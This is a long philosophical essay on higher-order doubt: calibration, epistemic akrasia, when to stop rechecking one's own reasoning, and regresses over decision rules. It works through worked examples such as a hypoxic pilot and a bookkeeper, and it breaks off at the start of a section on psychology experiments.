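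Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point to another drawback of allowing for such warnings. An ideally rational thinker who did so would predictably end up less accurate than one who ignored them, since her original conclusions were right. Real pilots, however, end up more accurate if they allow for the warnings. We can score a belief by squaring the difference between the confidence and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. If pilots who are right half the time all keep a confidence of 0.99, their average score is about 0.49. If they all move to 0.5, it is 0.25.

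A different complaint is that the view treats good and bad reasoners alike. In an example from Sliwa and Horowitz, Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence, Anton correctly to q and Ana incorrectly to not-q. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. Under White's formulation, Anton should be 0.6 confident of q and Ana 0.6 confident of not-q, and both are equally rational. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that a person should apply her expected reliability to the conclusion that her evidence really favours. Ana should then be 0.6 confident of q, which she rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt objects that Ana has no way to discover this. The two proposals agree when expected reliability is exactly 50 per cent, as Aisha's is, but the difference matters for a pilot who does slightly better than chance.

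### Keeping the belief

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no satisfactory theory of rationality can make room for this kind of defeat. Suppose that Aisha follows the rule of believing what her readings support, with an exception for signs of hypoxia. She might get evidence that she has misapplied the exception, so the amended rule would need a further exception, and so on. Ranking the rules does not help, because she would need another rule to say which one governs her present situation, and she could have grounds to doubt that one too. A single complete rule that covered every possible situation would end the series, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. And if that rule can be immune to doubt, the simple rule about believing what the readings support might as well be immune from the start. (Darren Bradley has defended the complete rule against her.)

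Philosophers who think Aisha should keep her belief about the fuel disagree about what else she should believe. On the steadfast view, which Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies defend in different forms, she should also go on believing that her evidence supports it. Her beliefs then fit together, but this response looks dogmatic. The advice "believe what your readings support" works for a pilot who calculated correctly, but a pilot who calculated wrongly would keep her mistaken answer, because it seems to her that the readings support it.

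On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, Aisha should be confident about the fuel, because her readings support that confidence, but she should also think that the readings may well not support it, because her altitude suggests that she misjudged them. Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson defend this view by arguing that a norm still applies to someone who has evidence that she has broken it. The result is a state in which someone holds a belief while judging that she ought not to hold it, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia, by analogy with weakness of will.

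Horowitz points out some odd consequences. If Aisha believes that she has enough fuel and also that her evidence does not support this, she must conclude that she reached the truth by luck. If she attributes her belief to hypoxia, she should even be glad of the hypoxia, because clear thinking would have led her to a false conclusion. If she does the same on twenty flights, counting each answer as correct because she is confident of it, she ends up with a perfect record that seems to show that altitude never affects her. Lasonen-Aarnio has since argued that Aisha responds correctly to her evidence about the fuel, but in doing so shows a disposition to ignore warnings, which will serve her badly in the long run. This accounts for much of our unease, though it doesn't help a pilot in the air decide whether to go on.

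Akrasia is not always so strange. In an example from Timothy Williamson, a woman looks at an unmarked clock whose only hand jumps from minute to minute. The hand points to 20, but she can see only roughly where it is. She should be most confident of the true position and less confident of positions further away. Suppose the right credences are 0.4 for the true minute, 0.2 for each neighbour and 0.1 for each of the next two. If the hand were at 19 or 21, her credence in 20 should be 0.2, and at 18 or 22 it should be 0.1. Averaging over the positions, she expects the rational credence in 20 to be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.26. Yet her own credence of 0.4 is what it should be. Elga and Horowitz accept the mismatch as rational because she can predict that her evidence will be misleading in this way. Aisha can make no such prediction, so the example does not show that her akrasia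 is rational. Smithies and others reject the example because they think nobody can be rationally uncertain about what her evidence supports.

A pilot who had read all these arguments might be unable to decide which view is right. Alexander, in *The Problem of Respecting Higher-Order Doubt* (2013), argues that she could not then fall back on suspending judgement. He imagines two friends, Alfred and Simon, who have studied the sceptical arguments and cannot decide whether they ought to believe that they have hands or suspend judgement about it. Alfred believes it and Simon suspends judgement. Simon complains that Alfred cannot defend his belief, and Alfred replies that Simon cannot defend suspending judgement either. If people may not hold attitudes they cannot endorse, both are at fault. Alexander's advice is to have no attitude to the question at all. That may work for the question of whether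 one has hands, but a pilot has to choose a course, and whichever she chooses, she treats the fuel as more or less likely to last.

### When the altimeter may be faulty

The choice between these views makes a difference when Aisha gets a reason to doubt the warning. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that her altimeter is faulty and that she is really flying too low for hypoxia. When nothing impairs her, she gets such calculations right 95 per cent of the time. If she matches her confidence to her expected reliability, she should take the average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

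0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68

When Aisha doubts the altimeter, she regains part of the confidence she lost because of the warning. In Dung's chains of arguments, an attack on the warning would have fully reinstated the fuel calculation. Here, her confidence in the calculation can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95, depending on how likely the altimeter is to be faulty. The sum that gives her confidence has the same form as the correction to Hume's argument. If Aisha were steadfast, she would not need this sum, because she would not have lowered her confidence after the warning.

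But Aisha works out the 0.68 in the same cockpit, so if hypoxia has spoiled her fuel calculation, it may have spoiled this one too. If she is as good at averaging as she is at calculating fuel, the chance that she averaged correctly is also 0.68. Knowing this doesn't give her a better number. The fuel question has only two possible answers, so if one is wrong the other is right, but a mistake in averaging could have produced almost any number, and the correct figure might be higher or lower. Unless she knows how hypoxic pilots tend to go wrong when they average, she can't tell how to correct it.

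She could repeat the fuel calculation. Suppose she gets the same answer and her slips on the two occasions are independent. Both calculations are right with probability 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.51, and they agree with probability about 0.66. Her confidence should rise from 0.68 to 0.77, mainly because agreement is a sign that she is thinking normally. If hypoxia would instead make her repeat the same slip, agreement is only weak evidence, and her confidence should rise only to about 0.69. She is unlikely to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

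A better remedy is to rely on reasoning unaffected by hypoxia. She could have worked out the figures before take-off and written them on a card, which is one way to apply White's requirement that the expected reliability be prior. She could also descend, measure her blood oxygen or radio someone on the ground. She still has to read the card or understand the reply, so each remedy works only if the impairment is partial.

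If Aisha had reason to distrust all her reasoning, she would have to use some of it to draw the sceptical conclusion. Some philosophers infer that such doubt cannot defeat everything at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to reconcile with impairment coming in degrees, since it is unclear where between mild and total impairment the doubt would lose its force. Christensen and Katia Vavova limit the scepticism by distinguishing two versions of independence. The first requires a person to revise her belief unless she has independent reason to trust her reasoning, which leads to scepticism very quickly. The second requires her to revise it only if she has good independent reason to think herself mistaken. The second version seems preferable. Aisha's altitude gives her such a reason, but the bare thought that she might be wrong does not.

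### Recalibration and where it stops

White's rule assigns one reliability to a conclusion, but people hold conclusions with different degrees of confidence, and their reliability can vary with the degree. Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), deals with this by using a calibration curve. For each credence that a person might have in a claim q, the curve gives the objective probability that q is true when she has that credence:

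PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here P is her credence, PR is the objective probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". A perfectly calibrated person's curve is the line y = x. Psychologists find that most people's curves depart from this line, and that people tend to be overconfident when their confidence is high.

In Roush's example, a witness is 0.95 confident that John is the murderer, because she saw the crime, and then learns that confident eyewitnesses are wrong more often than anyone had imagined. Let q be the claim that John is the murderer. She now believes that her credence in q is x, and that when her credence is x, the objective probability of q is y. Under a natural assumption, these beliefs together imply that the objective probability of q is y. By the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, a person's credence should match what she takes the objective probability to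 be, so she should move from x to y. The curve gives both the size and the direction of this correction.

This rule has some advantages over the ones above. The person's original confidence still matters, because it determines which point on the curve applies to her. Ana could also follow the rule, because she would need to know how confident she was but not which conclusion her evidence really favoured.

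The rule also avoids the problem with modest self-doubt, which arose because the bookkeeper was certain of her own credence. Roush denies that rationality requires this certainty, since a person's own credences are empirical facts about her. If the witness is even slightly uncertain of her credence, she can coherently believe that her confidence is far from the objective probability. Until she corrects herself, she violates the Principal Principle but not the axioms of probability.

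Suppose that a person's curve takes 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.6. If she starts at 0.9, she should move to 0.7 and stop there, because the curve describes her uncorrected judgements. Of every hundred claims that she first believed to degree 0.9, seventy are true, so 0.7 is the right credence for them. The figure of 0.6 applies to a different group of claims, those in which she had a credence of 0.7 to begin with. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the curve again to her corrected credence, and doing so repeatedly could bring back something like Hume's decline.

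A second correction would need its own record of cases in which she started at 0.9 and corrected herself to 0.7. If she had kept such a record and only 65 in a hundred of those claims had turned out true, perhaps because she had measured her curve on easier questions, she should move to 0.65. A third correction would need cases that had gone from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.65. Each group is smaller than the last, so she soon runs out of cases.

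Roush concludes that a person should stop second-guessing herself when she runs out of higher-order evidence, and suspects that this often happens after the first step. She compares recalibration to ordinary learning, where people revise their beliefs when new evidence comes in but do not count the same evidence twice. She thinks chronic second-guessers believe they are asking the same question each time, so they do not notice that they have no evidence to answer the latest one.

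This is a much better reason to stop than fatigue, which was Hume's explanation. It assumes that a person has no reason to change her mind if she has no evidence about the direction of her remaining errors. That seems right, but her final credence may still be inaccurate, and she still has to read the curve correctly. Roush and colleagues report a proof that recalibration leads to the truth in the long run, given a suitable stream of evidence, but the proof covers only claims that could have been false. They did not yet see how to extend it to mathematical truths, and much of what Aisha is unsure about is arithmetic.

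### Mistakes about what rationality requires

Aisha might also be wrong about what she ought to believe, given her readings. Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." If a gauge sticks, Aisha can reason perfectly and still believe something false about her fuel. She may also be rationally uncertain about which situation she is in. But if she has a false belief about what rationality requires of her in that situation, she has made a process error as well as a truth error.

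An earlier draft, *In Defense of Right Reason* (2012), starts from the premise that akrasia is irrational and argues by contradiction. Suppose that rationality requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel, and that she could also rationally believe that rationality forbids that belief. To be fully rational while holding the second belief, she must also hold the first, since rationality requires it. She would then have a belief that she thinks rationality forbids, which is akrasia. Since akrasia is irrational, the second belief cannot have been rational. Titelbaum needs further argument to extend this result to every false belief about rationality.

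The proof does not depend on how much evidence Aisha has for her mistaken belief, so Titelbaum holds that nobody can have evidence that is misleading, all things considered, about what is rational. On this view, if an excellent teacher tells a student that rationality forbids an inference that it actually requires, the student would be irrational to believe her. Titelbaum also uses the thesis to defend requirements of logical omniscience, which are as demanding as the probability axioms under which the bookkeeper was certain of her sum from the start.

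Claire Field, in *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), rejects the thesis. She begins from the platitude that a belief can be rational and mistaken, whatever its subject matter. She agrees that this causes trouble for beliefs about rationality if one also accepts two other plausible claims, that rational people follow their own judgements about what rationality requires (the enkratic principle) and that the requirements of rationality apply universally. If Aisha makes a rational mistake about what her readings require, the enkratic principle forbids the very belief that the universal requirements tell her to hold.

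Titelbaum avoids the conflict by denying that there are rational mistakes about rationality. Anyone who agrees with Field must weaken the enkratic principle, allow exceptions to the requirements, or accept the conflict, as Christensen does. The unmarked clock gives some support to weakening the enkratic principle, because it casts doubt on the premise that akrasia is always irrational. Field's platitude is also very hard to give up, since careful people disagree about the difficult question of what rationality requires.

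Even if Titelbaum is right, his thesis would not end Aisha's doubts. She could be sure that any mistake about what rationality requires is irrational and still not know whether she had made one.

### Rules that apply to themselves

Philosophers who think that Aisha should yield to the warning face a problem with their own rule. Suppose Sam accepts the rule that one should become less confident in a conclusion when one gets good evidence of having reached it unreliably. He then finds that many philosophers who are as able and well informed as he is reject the rule. By his own standard, this is evidence that he may have reasoned badly about it, so he should become less confident in it. But if he gives it up, he loses his reason for giving it up, because the disagreement counted against his belief only under the rule. When he takes the rule up again, the disagreement defeats it again. His position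 resembles the self-attacking argument in Dung's theory.

Elga answers by exempting the rule from doubts about itself. He draws on an argument by David Lewis and Hartry Field that our most fundamental methods of forming beliefs must recommend themselves. No pilot could obey a flight manual that required her to follow both its own fuel tables and a rival manual with different tables. Similarly, a rule that could require Sam to abandon it would give him incompatible instructions.

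Lasonen-Aarnio's question returns here, because if one rule can be immune to doubt, the rule that Aisha should believe what her readings support might be too. Elga can reply that the exemption is not arbitrary, because only a rule about how to respond to doubt gives incompatible instructions when it applies to itself. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only what a coherent rule must look like, and Sam's critics may still be right that he has chosen the wrong rule.

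Some philosophers suggest that Sam should hold an attitude weaker than belief towards the rule, so that there is no belief for the disagreement to defeat. Christensen instead denies that the loop starts. On his view, Sam may rationally come to doubt the rule, but the rule doesn't require him to switch to whichever rule he now thinks best. It still applies to him, as it does to people who have never heard of it. Sam should therefore keep lowering his confidence when he gets evidence of impairment, while doubting that rationality requires him to. This is akrasia again, at a higher level, so anyone who objected to it when the pilot kept her belief about the fuel has to explain why it is acceptable here.

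## When a reasoner may stop checking

Roush advised reasoners to stop second-guessing themselves when they have no more evidence about their errors. But anyone who finishes a long piece of reasoning still has a little evidence, because she knows that reasoning of that length sometimes goes wrong. If the bookkeeper is 99 per cent sure that she added her column properly, she still has to decide what to do about the 1 per cent chance that she didn't.

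The philosopher Julia Staffel approaches this by asking how an intellectually humble person, who judges her own performance accurately, would reason. Such a person does not accept a conclusion while she seriously doubts the reasoning behind it, but she doesn't wait for certainty either, since no human reasoner can have it. Staffel uses the name "adjustment view" for a tempting addition to this account: a person should deliberate until she is confident enough that she has reasoned correctly, then count any remaining uncertainty as part of her evidence. Staffel doesn't attribute the view to anyone in exactly this form, but she thinks it follows naturally from the popular idea that people must always adjust their beliefs to evidence of their own fallibility.

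### Adjustments that need adjusting

The bookkeeper has to make an inference to allow for the 1 per cent, and she might slip in making it, just as she might have when she averaged her layers of doubt. According to the adjustment view, the chance of that slip is more evidence, so she has to make a second adjustment. That adjustment is another inference with its own chance of error, so she never reaches a conclusion that takes account of all her evidence.

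Christensen had accepted that the ideals of rationality conflict when a person has reason to doubt a correct piece of reasoning. Staffel thinks the problem is worse, because a person who tries to settle the conflict by giving each ideal some weight could also make a mistake in working out the compromise.

This regress resembles Hume's but does not require each doubt to lower confidence in the belief. Staffel agrees with Hume's critics that an adjustment can raise confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged. She argues that the bookkeeper always has another adjustment to consider, however small, before being entitled to her conclusion.

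Staffel argues that the bookkeeper would still have to consider whether she had made a mistake even if she weighed the figures and her own fallibility together before forming any opinion, because that single process could also go wrong. Allowing for slips in advance isn't enough either, on Staffel's view, because evidence about how a particular piece of reasoning went exists only once the reasoning is over. Staffel compares the reasoner to a car maker that knows what share of its cars have defects. If a machine part broke while one particular car was on the line, the general figure is too low for that car, and nobody could have known this before the car was built.

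That answer is convincing when there is some evidence of how the reasoning went, such as the telephone ringing halfway down the column. Without such evidence, a general figure seems good enough. If the bookkeeper knows how often her final totals turn out right, after all her adjustments, that figure covers slips at every stage, and she has no more specific evidence to weigh against it. She could still misread her records, though, and the adjustment view applies even to a tiny chance of error.

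### What the regress shows

Staffel starts from two assumptions: that people can reach justified conclusions by complex reasoning, and that the adjustment view correctly describes part of how humble people do it. The regress shows that at least one of them is false, and she considers four diagnoses. A critic of the adjustment view could say that it fails to explain how anyone reaches a justified conclusion, or that it explains this but sets conditions a human would need infinitely many steps to meet. A defender could say that only ideal reasoners reach fully justified conclusions. The most drastic diagnosis is that nobody reaches them, ideal or not. Staffel dismisses this one quickly, because accepting it would mean giving up a central aim of epistemology on the strength of a single account of humility.

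If only ideal reasoners succeed, something must stop the regress for them. It might be their knowledge that their reasoning is perfect. Staffel objects that whether a piece of reasoning went well is an empirical fact, and ideally rational people need not know every empirical fact. Appealing to this knowledge also doesn't answer the original question, which was how to reason without it.

Staffel doesn't rule out that ideal reasoners can complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, or that their adjustments converge to a fixed point, but she suspects that the only reason to assume either is to stop the regress. She also doubts that human adjustments would have a fixed point, because each one is a separate act of reasoning that produces new evidence about itself.

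Staffel thinks the most promising way to end the regress relies on the simplicity of some inferences. When a person infers q from "p" and "if p then q", most philosophers think her conclusion is justified immediately, without any review. Adjusting a credence for possible error is not so simple for us, but it might be for a mind without our limitations, which could then make one adjustment and stop. This is in tension with Joshua Schechter's argument, which Staffel cites with approval, that even the most basic inferences carry some risk of error. If they do, the ideal reasoner can stop only because she is allowed to disregard a small enough risk, and it is hard to see why human reasoners should not be allowed to do the same.

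A defender of the adjustment view must also say what people should do. Staffel suggests they could approximate the ideal. When reasoning goes well, each adjustment is usually smaller than the last, so after one or two steps a person is close to where an ideal reasoner would end up. She may then stop because further improvement is not worth the effort, or because the next adjustment is too fine for anyone to make. But she would have only a practical excuse for stopping, and her conclusion would never be fully justified.

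### Setting a benchmark

Staffel prefers to replace the adjustment view with the benchmark view, on which a person may form a conclusion only if she can reasonably judge that the reasoning behind it meets a suitable standard of quality. If it does, she may ignore the small remaining chance of error, and her conclusion is justified without qualification. A conceited person sets the benchmark too low, and an anxious person sets it so high that she never finishes. The right level can vary, since matters of life and death deserve a stricter standard and very hard questions may force us to accept a looser one.

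Staffel leaves the benchmark unspecified so that it can match different theories of knowledge that do not demand certainty. It could be a minimum confidence in having reasoned well, or a list of mistakes that the reasoner must rule out. It could also require that a mistake would have been abnormal in the circumstances, or that the method is reliable.

The benchmark view's condition is that it *would be* reasonable for the bookkeeper to judge that her reasoning meets the benchmark. She does not have to make that judgement, so she needs no further reasoning that would have to meet the benchmark too. If she adds carefully and notices nothing amiss, she can satisfy the condition without assessing herself at all. The benchmark view therefore stops the regress, unlike the adjustment view.

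The benchmark marks when a provisional opinion can become a conclusion. Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes attitudes people form while they are still reasoning from those they form at the end, and argues that different norms apply to the two. While the bookkeeper is still going over the column, 126 is only the figure she has so far, and she would be wrong to enter it in the ledger.

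Small chances of error add up, which is a difficulty for the benchmark view. If the bookkeeper ignores the 1 per cent chance of error in each of the hundred totals in her ledger, she will conclude that the whole ledger is right, although it probably contains an error. Staffel could reply that the inference from the hundred totals to the whole ledger is another piece of reasoning, and that it falls well short of the benchmark. That seems right, but it means that the bookkeeper can enter each total without further adjustment only if she remembers the 1 per cent for when someone asks about the whole ledger.

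The view also assumes that a reasoner can tell roughly how well she has reasoned. This assumption fails for a pilot with hypoxia. Once Aisha reads her altimeter, she can no longer reasonably judge that her calculation meets the benchmark, so the view still gives sensible advice. But it relies on a difference between her doubt, which she must heed, and the doubts that everyone may ignore.

### Which doubts to heed

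In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield argues that someone who aims only at accuracy can find no good reason to draw this line. She describes doubting a belief as setting aside some of one's commitments and asking whether one can reason back to the belief from the rest. For example, on her way to work she hears a story about a house fire and wonders whether she left her stove on. She remembers cleaning it just before she went out, and she would have noticed then if it were on, so she regains her belief that it is off.

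Schoenfield contrasts this with a case like Aisha's. A detective works all night on a jewel theft with two suspects and concludes that Lucy did it. Her partner then warns her that her late-night conclusions are right no more often than chance. If she sets aside the night's reasoning, she returns to her original credence of 0.5 and can't recover her belief, so many philosophers think she should give it up. But if people set aside all reasoning from past experience, they can't recover the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow either, and hardly anyone thinks they should give that up.

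Christensen and Vavova's principle separates the two cases, because only the detective has good independent reason to think herself mistaken. Schoenfield asks what reasoning the detective can use to decide whether to accept this principle. If she can still use the night's reasoning, she can use it to dismiss the warning, as Aisha could have used her calculation. Since she wants to be accurate, she should use everything she has, so she will keep her belief. If she has already set the reasoning aside, she has nothing to support confidence above 0.5, so she will give the belief up. A person who has already set aside all reasoning from experience will likewise give up the sunrise. The decision depends entirely on the person's starting commitments, and the principle makes no difference. No starting point is neutral, because any set of commitments either permits her to use the reasoning or does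 not.

Schoenfield also explains that the principle sounds right because a person who has a good and undefeated reason to think she made a mistake should think so. But the principle concerns the reasons she *would* have if she knew less, which may not be the reasons she has now. The detective need not defer just because a less well-informed neighbour has good reason to think her wrong.

She concludes that we can't settle by deliberation whether to give in to a doubt, and suspects that our habits of doing so are a product of evolution. She imagines designing a robot to explore Mars. A designer who was certain that the robot would always reason perfectly would want it to ignore any Martians who told it that such robots malfunction. If the designer thought that the robot's calculations were no better than chance when its battery was low, she would program it to discard a result and return to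 its earlier probability whenever it found the battery low. But she would not want it to abandon its beliefs about Earth just because it had never been there. The robot would heed exactly the doubts that its designer had about it, and it might search for a principle connecting them and find none.

The designer has an advantage over the detective because she chooses the rule before the robot has reached any conclusion. The detective could do the same. While she is alert and does not yet know which way the evidence in her next case will point, she could resolve never to rely on anything she concludes after midnight. Her record supports this resolution, and she would adopt it for the sake of accuracy. Schoenfield would warn her that it does not answer scepticism, since she relies on past experience when she consults her record. That is true, but someone deciding when to stop rechecking a sum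 has usually not set past experience aside.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* raises a further problem for planning ahead. An ideally rational person would already know, before the case began, what any body of evidence would support, so from her point of view the most accurate plan is to believe whatever the evidence supports and ignore later news about her tiredness. The paper considers whether people could avoid this problem by treating their own reasoning as an instrument. If a wall looks red to someone and she then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance, she should return to whatever credence she had before she looked. Ordinary probability theory handles this case easily, but according to the paper it cannot handle a doubt about what one's evidence rationally supports in the same way, because a rational person's starting credences already contain the answer. The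 paper suggests keeping the comparison with an instrument but no longer describing such doubts as doubts about what is rational.

This would mean that the bookkeeper asks how often the answers she reaches this way are right, instead of whether she reasoned as she should have. She can then treat a check as something that takes effort and has a known effect.

### What another check is worth

Suppose that a right answer is worth 100 to her, a wrong one is worth nothing, and her answer is right with probability 0.9. She can review it and adopt whatever answer the review gives. Two numbers describe such a check. The keep rate is the probability that a right answer is still right afterwards, here 0.95. The repair rate is the probability that a wrong answer is right afterwards, here 0.8. After one check, the probability that her answer is right is

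0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935

The check has therefore gained her 3.5. A second check raises the probability to 0.935 × 0.95 + 0.065 × 0.8, or 0.94025, and gains only about 0.5. If each check costs 1 in time and effort, the figures are as follows:

| Number of checks | Probability of a right answer | Gain from the last check | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.935 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
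| 2 | 0.940 | 0.525 | 2.025 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.079 | 1.104 |

The rule has the same form as the correction to Hume's argument, so the probability approaches a fixed point of 0.8/0.85, or about 0.941. After the first check, any number of further checks can gain her at most about 0.6 in total, and each costs 1, so one check is enough.

Higher stakes justify more checks, but each check gains only 15% as much as the one before, so the stakes have to rise almost sevenfold to make one more worthwhile. She should check twice if the right answer were worth 1,000 and four times if it were worth 10,000.

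A check can do harm even if it takes no time or effort. If the reasoner starts with a 0.96 probability of being right, which is above the fixed point, a check lowers it to 0.944, because it makes more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. An excellent reasoner should therefore not revise her answers using a mediocre method of checking.

This calculation assumes that she knows all three probabilities and that the keep and repair rates stay the same from one check to the next. The second assumption is doubtful, because mistakes that survive one check are likely to be hard to see, so a second check will probably repair a smaller share of them. If its repair rate were only 0.4, the second check would leave her worse off, lowering the probability from 0.935 to about 0.914.

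The table also assumes that she fixes the number of checks beforehand. She can do better by checking once, then checking again only if the first check changes her answer. Suppose a check that fails to correct a wrong answer leaves it unchanged. The first check then leaves her answer unchanged seven times in eight, and an unchanged answer has a probability of about 0.98 of being right. A changed answer has a probability of only 0.64 of being right. A second check would raise this to about 0.9, a gain of more than 25 before subtracting 1 for the check.

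If the first check leaves a reasoner's answer unchanged, a second check is useless even if it takes no effort, because she should keep her answer whatever the second check shows. If it contradicted her, her answer would still be right with a probability of about 0.73. But to see this, she has to weigh the results of both checks, which takes more reasoning than adopting the latest answer.

### Deciding whether to decide

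The effort the bookkeeper spent on these sums may not have been worthwhile. Suppose that half of her problems are like the one above, and that the other half are easier, so that she gets them right with probability 0.98. If she adopts whatever a check gives her, checking an easy problem loses her 3.3 and also takes effort worth 1. Checking every problem would then lose her 0.9 on average, so she would do better never to check. Sorting the problems first and checking only the hard ones would gain her 1.25 on average, minus the effort of sorting. She should therefore sort if that effort is worth less than 1.25, but finding out whether it is also takes effort, and she could ask whether that effort is worthwhile too.

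The economists Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser analysed this regress in 1988. If finding the best option takes effort, then deciding how much effort to put in is another problem with a best solution, which also takes effort to find. At each level, a person can weigh the effort against the benefits only if she takes both as known, and how she came to know them is a question for the next level up.

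A rough limit on what further checks could gain is sometimes enough to end the series. The bookkeeper knows that all the checks after the first could together gain her at most 0.6 if she adopts each result in turn. Thinking about whether to make them cannot gain her more than the checks themselves could, so if the thinking would cost 1, she should stop at once without settling the question. She needs to know the limit, which she may have learned years ago from her records, but not the solution at any higher level.

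Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar ideas to programs that must act under time pressure, such as game-playing programs. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the program's eventual choice, minus what the program loses by the delay. The program keeps carrying out the most valuable computation available and makes its move when none has a positive value. Calculating these values exactly could take longer than the computations themselves, so Russell and Wefald used quick estimates based on statistics gathered beforehand and looked only one computation ahead.

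A reasoner who looks only one check ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the bookkeeper's first check left her answer unchanged. One contrary result should not persuade her to change it, but two independent ones should, because they would reduce the probability that it is right to about 0.14. If she considers only the next check, she will see no benefit in it and stop, even if making two checks would be worthwhile. Russell and Wefald's method assumes that such cases are not too common, that the harm from delay is known, and that past statistics apply to the present problem. It also assumes that estimating the value of a check takes so little computation that nobody needs to ask whether to do it. The regress then ends at a level where the program follows a procedure its designers chose, without deliberating.

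The economist Barton Lipman addressed the regress in a 1991 paper on "how to decide how to decide". He modelled a person who is unsure what her own calculations would show, and he treated every way of deciding as an option alongside the ordinary acts. She has beliefs about how good these procedures are, beliefs about procedures for choosing among them, and so on through all the finite levels and beyond. An act is justified if she judges it at least as good as everything else she could do, including further deliberation at any level.

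Lipman's model shows that we can describe a limited reasoner's choice coherently despite the regress. But it doesn't give her a method she could carry out, because the hierarchy is infinite. It also assumes that she already has an opinion about the value of every procedure. Those opinions may be wrong, and then she will be justified, from her own point of view, in stopping too early or too late.

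In 2014 the philosopher Hanti Lin proposed a standard that is much easier to satisfy. He argued that deliberation has to stop after finitely many steps, and that a person is justified in stopping once deliberating about how to deliberate is no longer *obviously* better than taking one of the available acts. She doesn't have to prove that stopping is best, though she still has to recognise what is obvious. Like the benchmark view, this standard lets her act while some doubts remain.

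### Doubts about the rule for choosing

All the calculations above multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This is the expected value rule, the most widely accepted rule for choosing under uncertainty. But some philosophers think a person may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes. A cautious bookkeeper might want a second check even if it costs more than it gains on average. If she is unsure whether to be cautious, she needs a rule for choosing between the two rules, and she could be unsure about that one too.

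The economist Philip Trammell found conditions under which this regress settles. In one of his examples, a person can take a gamble worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, or a guaranteed 1/3. She gives probability 1/2 to the rule of expected value and 1/2 to a cautious rule that averages the expected value with the worst possible value. The gamble is worth 1/2 under the first rule and 1/4 under the cautious one.

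She then has two values for the gamble, each with probability one half, and she can apply the same two rules to them. The expected value of 1/2 and 1/4 is 3/8, and the cautious value is the average of 3/8 and 1/4, or 5/16. At the next level, the values are 11/32 and 21/64. The gap between the two values shrinks to a quarter of its size at every level, and both approach 1/3.

So the gamble is worth exactly as much to her as the certain third. She can discover this by proving what the sequence converges to, which takes a few lines of algebra. Climbing a few levels would not show it, because at every finite level the rule of expected value slightly favours the gamble and the cautious rule slightly favours the certain third.

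Trammell proves that a person's uncertainty always settles on one value for each act if the following conditions hold:

- She takes only finitely many rules seriously, and each of them gives a value in every case.
- A small change in the values that go into a rule makes only a small change in the value that comes out.
- The correct rule is the same at every level, so that she has the same rules to choose from, with the same probabilities, all the way up.
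- She accepts a principle of dominance. If all the values she takes seriously for an act are at least x, and some are higher, then the act is worth more than x to her. The same holds in the other direction.

Whenever the rules disagree about an act, dominance requires the next level to give values strictly inside the range of disagreement, so the range keeps shrinking. The requirement about small changes ensures that it shrinks to a single value. Trammell can drop both that requirement and the requirement that every level use the same rule if the levels continue beyond all the finite ones.

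The condition most likely to fail is dominance, because some well-known rules break it. Suppose that an act is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise worth 0, and that the alternative is worth 0.0001 for certain. A person gives a probability of 0.99 to the rule of expected value and 0.01 to a rule that values every act by its worst possible outcome. The worst-outcome rule values the first act at 0 at every level. The rule of expected value averages in that 0 at each level after the first, so it values the act at 0.99 at the first level, 0.99 squared at the second, and so on. By the 917th level, this value is below 0.0001, so the rule ranks the act below the alternative despite the act's 99% chance of being worth 1.

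This decline has the same cause as Hume's, since a failure at any level reduces the value to 0. Trammell calls such rules stubborn. If the person also gave some probability to a rule that values acts by their best possible outcome, the two stubborn rules would keep the range from ever shrinking to a point. He shows that the range still shrinks to a point if infinitely many levels have no stubborn rules, however rare those levels are. But he admits that he cannot exclude stubborn rules.

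Trammell also has to assume that the values at every level share one scale. The philosopher William MacAskill had described a case in which they do not. One act is better by 1 with probability 18/23, and the other is better by 4 with probability 5/23. MacAskill chose two rules, with the same pair of probabilities, so that one level up the advantages are exactly reversed once we multiply all the values by 11.5. If a person may rescale in this way at every level, her preference flips back and forth forever. Trammell rules this out by defining the value that a rule assigns to an act as what the act would be worth to her if she knew that the rule was correct.

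Trammell's result requires a person to have probabilities for the rules at every level, a single scale for their verdicts, and no doubts about dominance. If she doubts dominance, that doubt can start a new regress. Trammell grants that people may seldom or never be certain of his conditions. He also sets aside the limits of human reasoning, so his proof shows that an answer exists but not that a person with those limits will find it.

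The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks she does not have to, because a person with limited powers cannot be obliged to work out an infinite hierarchy, even one with a fixed point. He thinks she is justified if she does her best to act rightly given her uncertainty, and that the series ends there. He accepts that this norm must then apply to everyone, whatever they believe about norms. A bookkeeper who doubts it is still bound by it, just as Sam was by the rule he had come to doubt.

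## Experiments on people who judge their own judgements

Hume thought the mind is strained after two or three levels of doubt. Psychologists can test this by asking people to judge something simple, then to judge that judgement, and so on. They can also record how people revise their answers, how repeated checking affects them, and when they give up.

### Confidence in one's confidence

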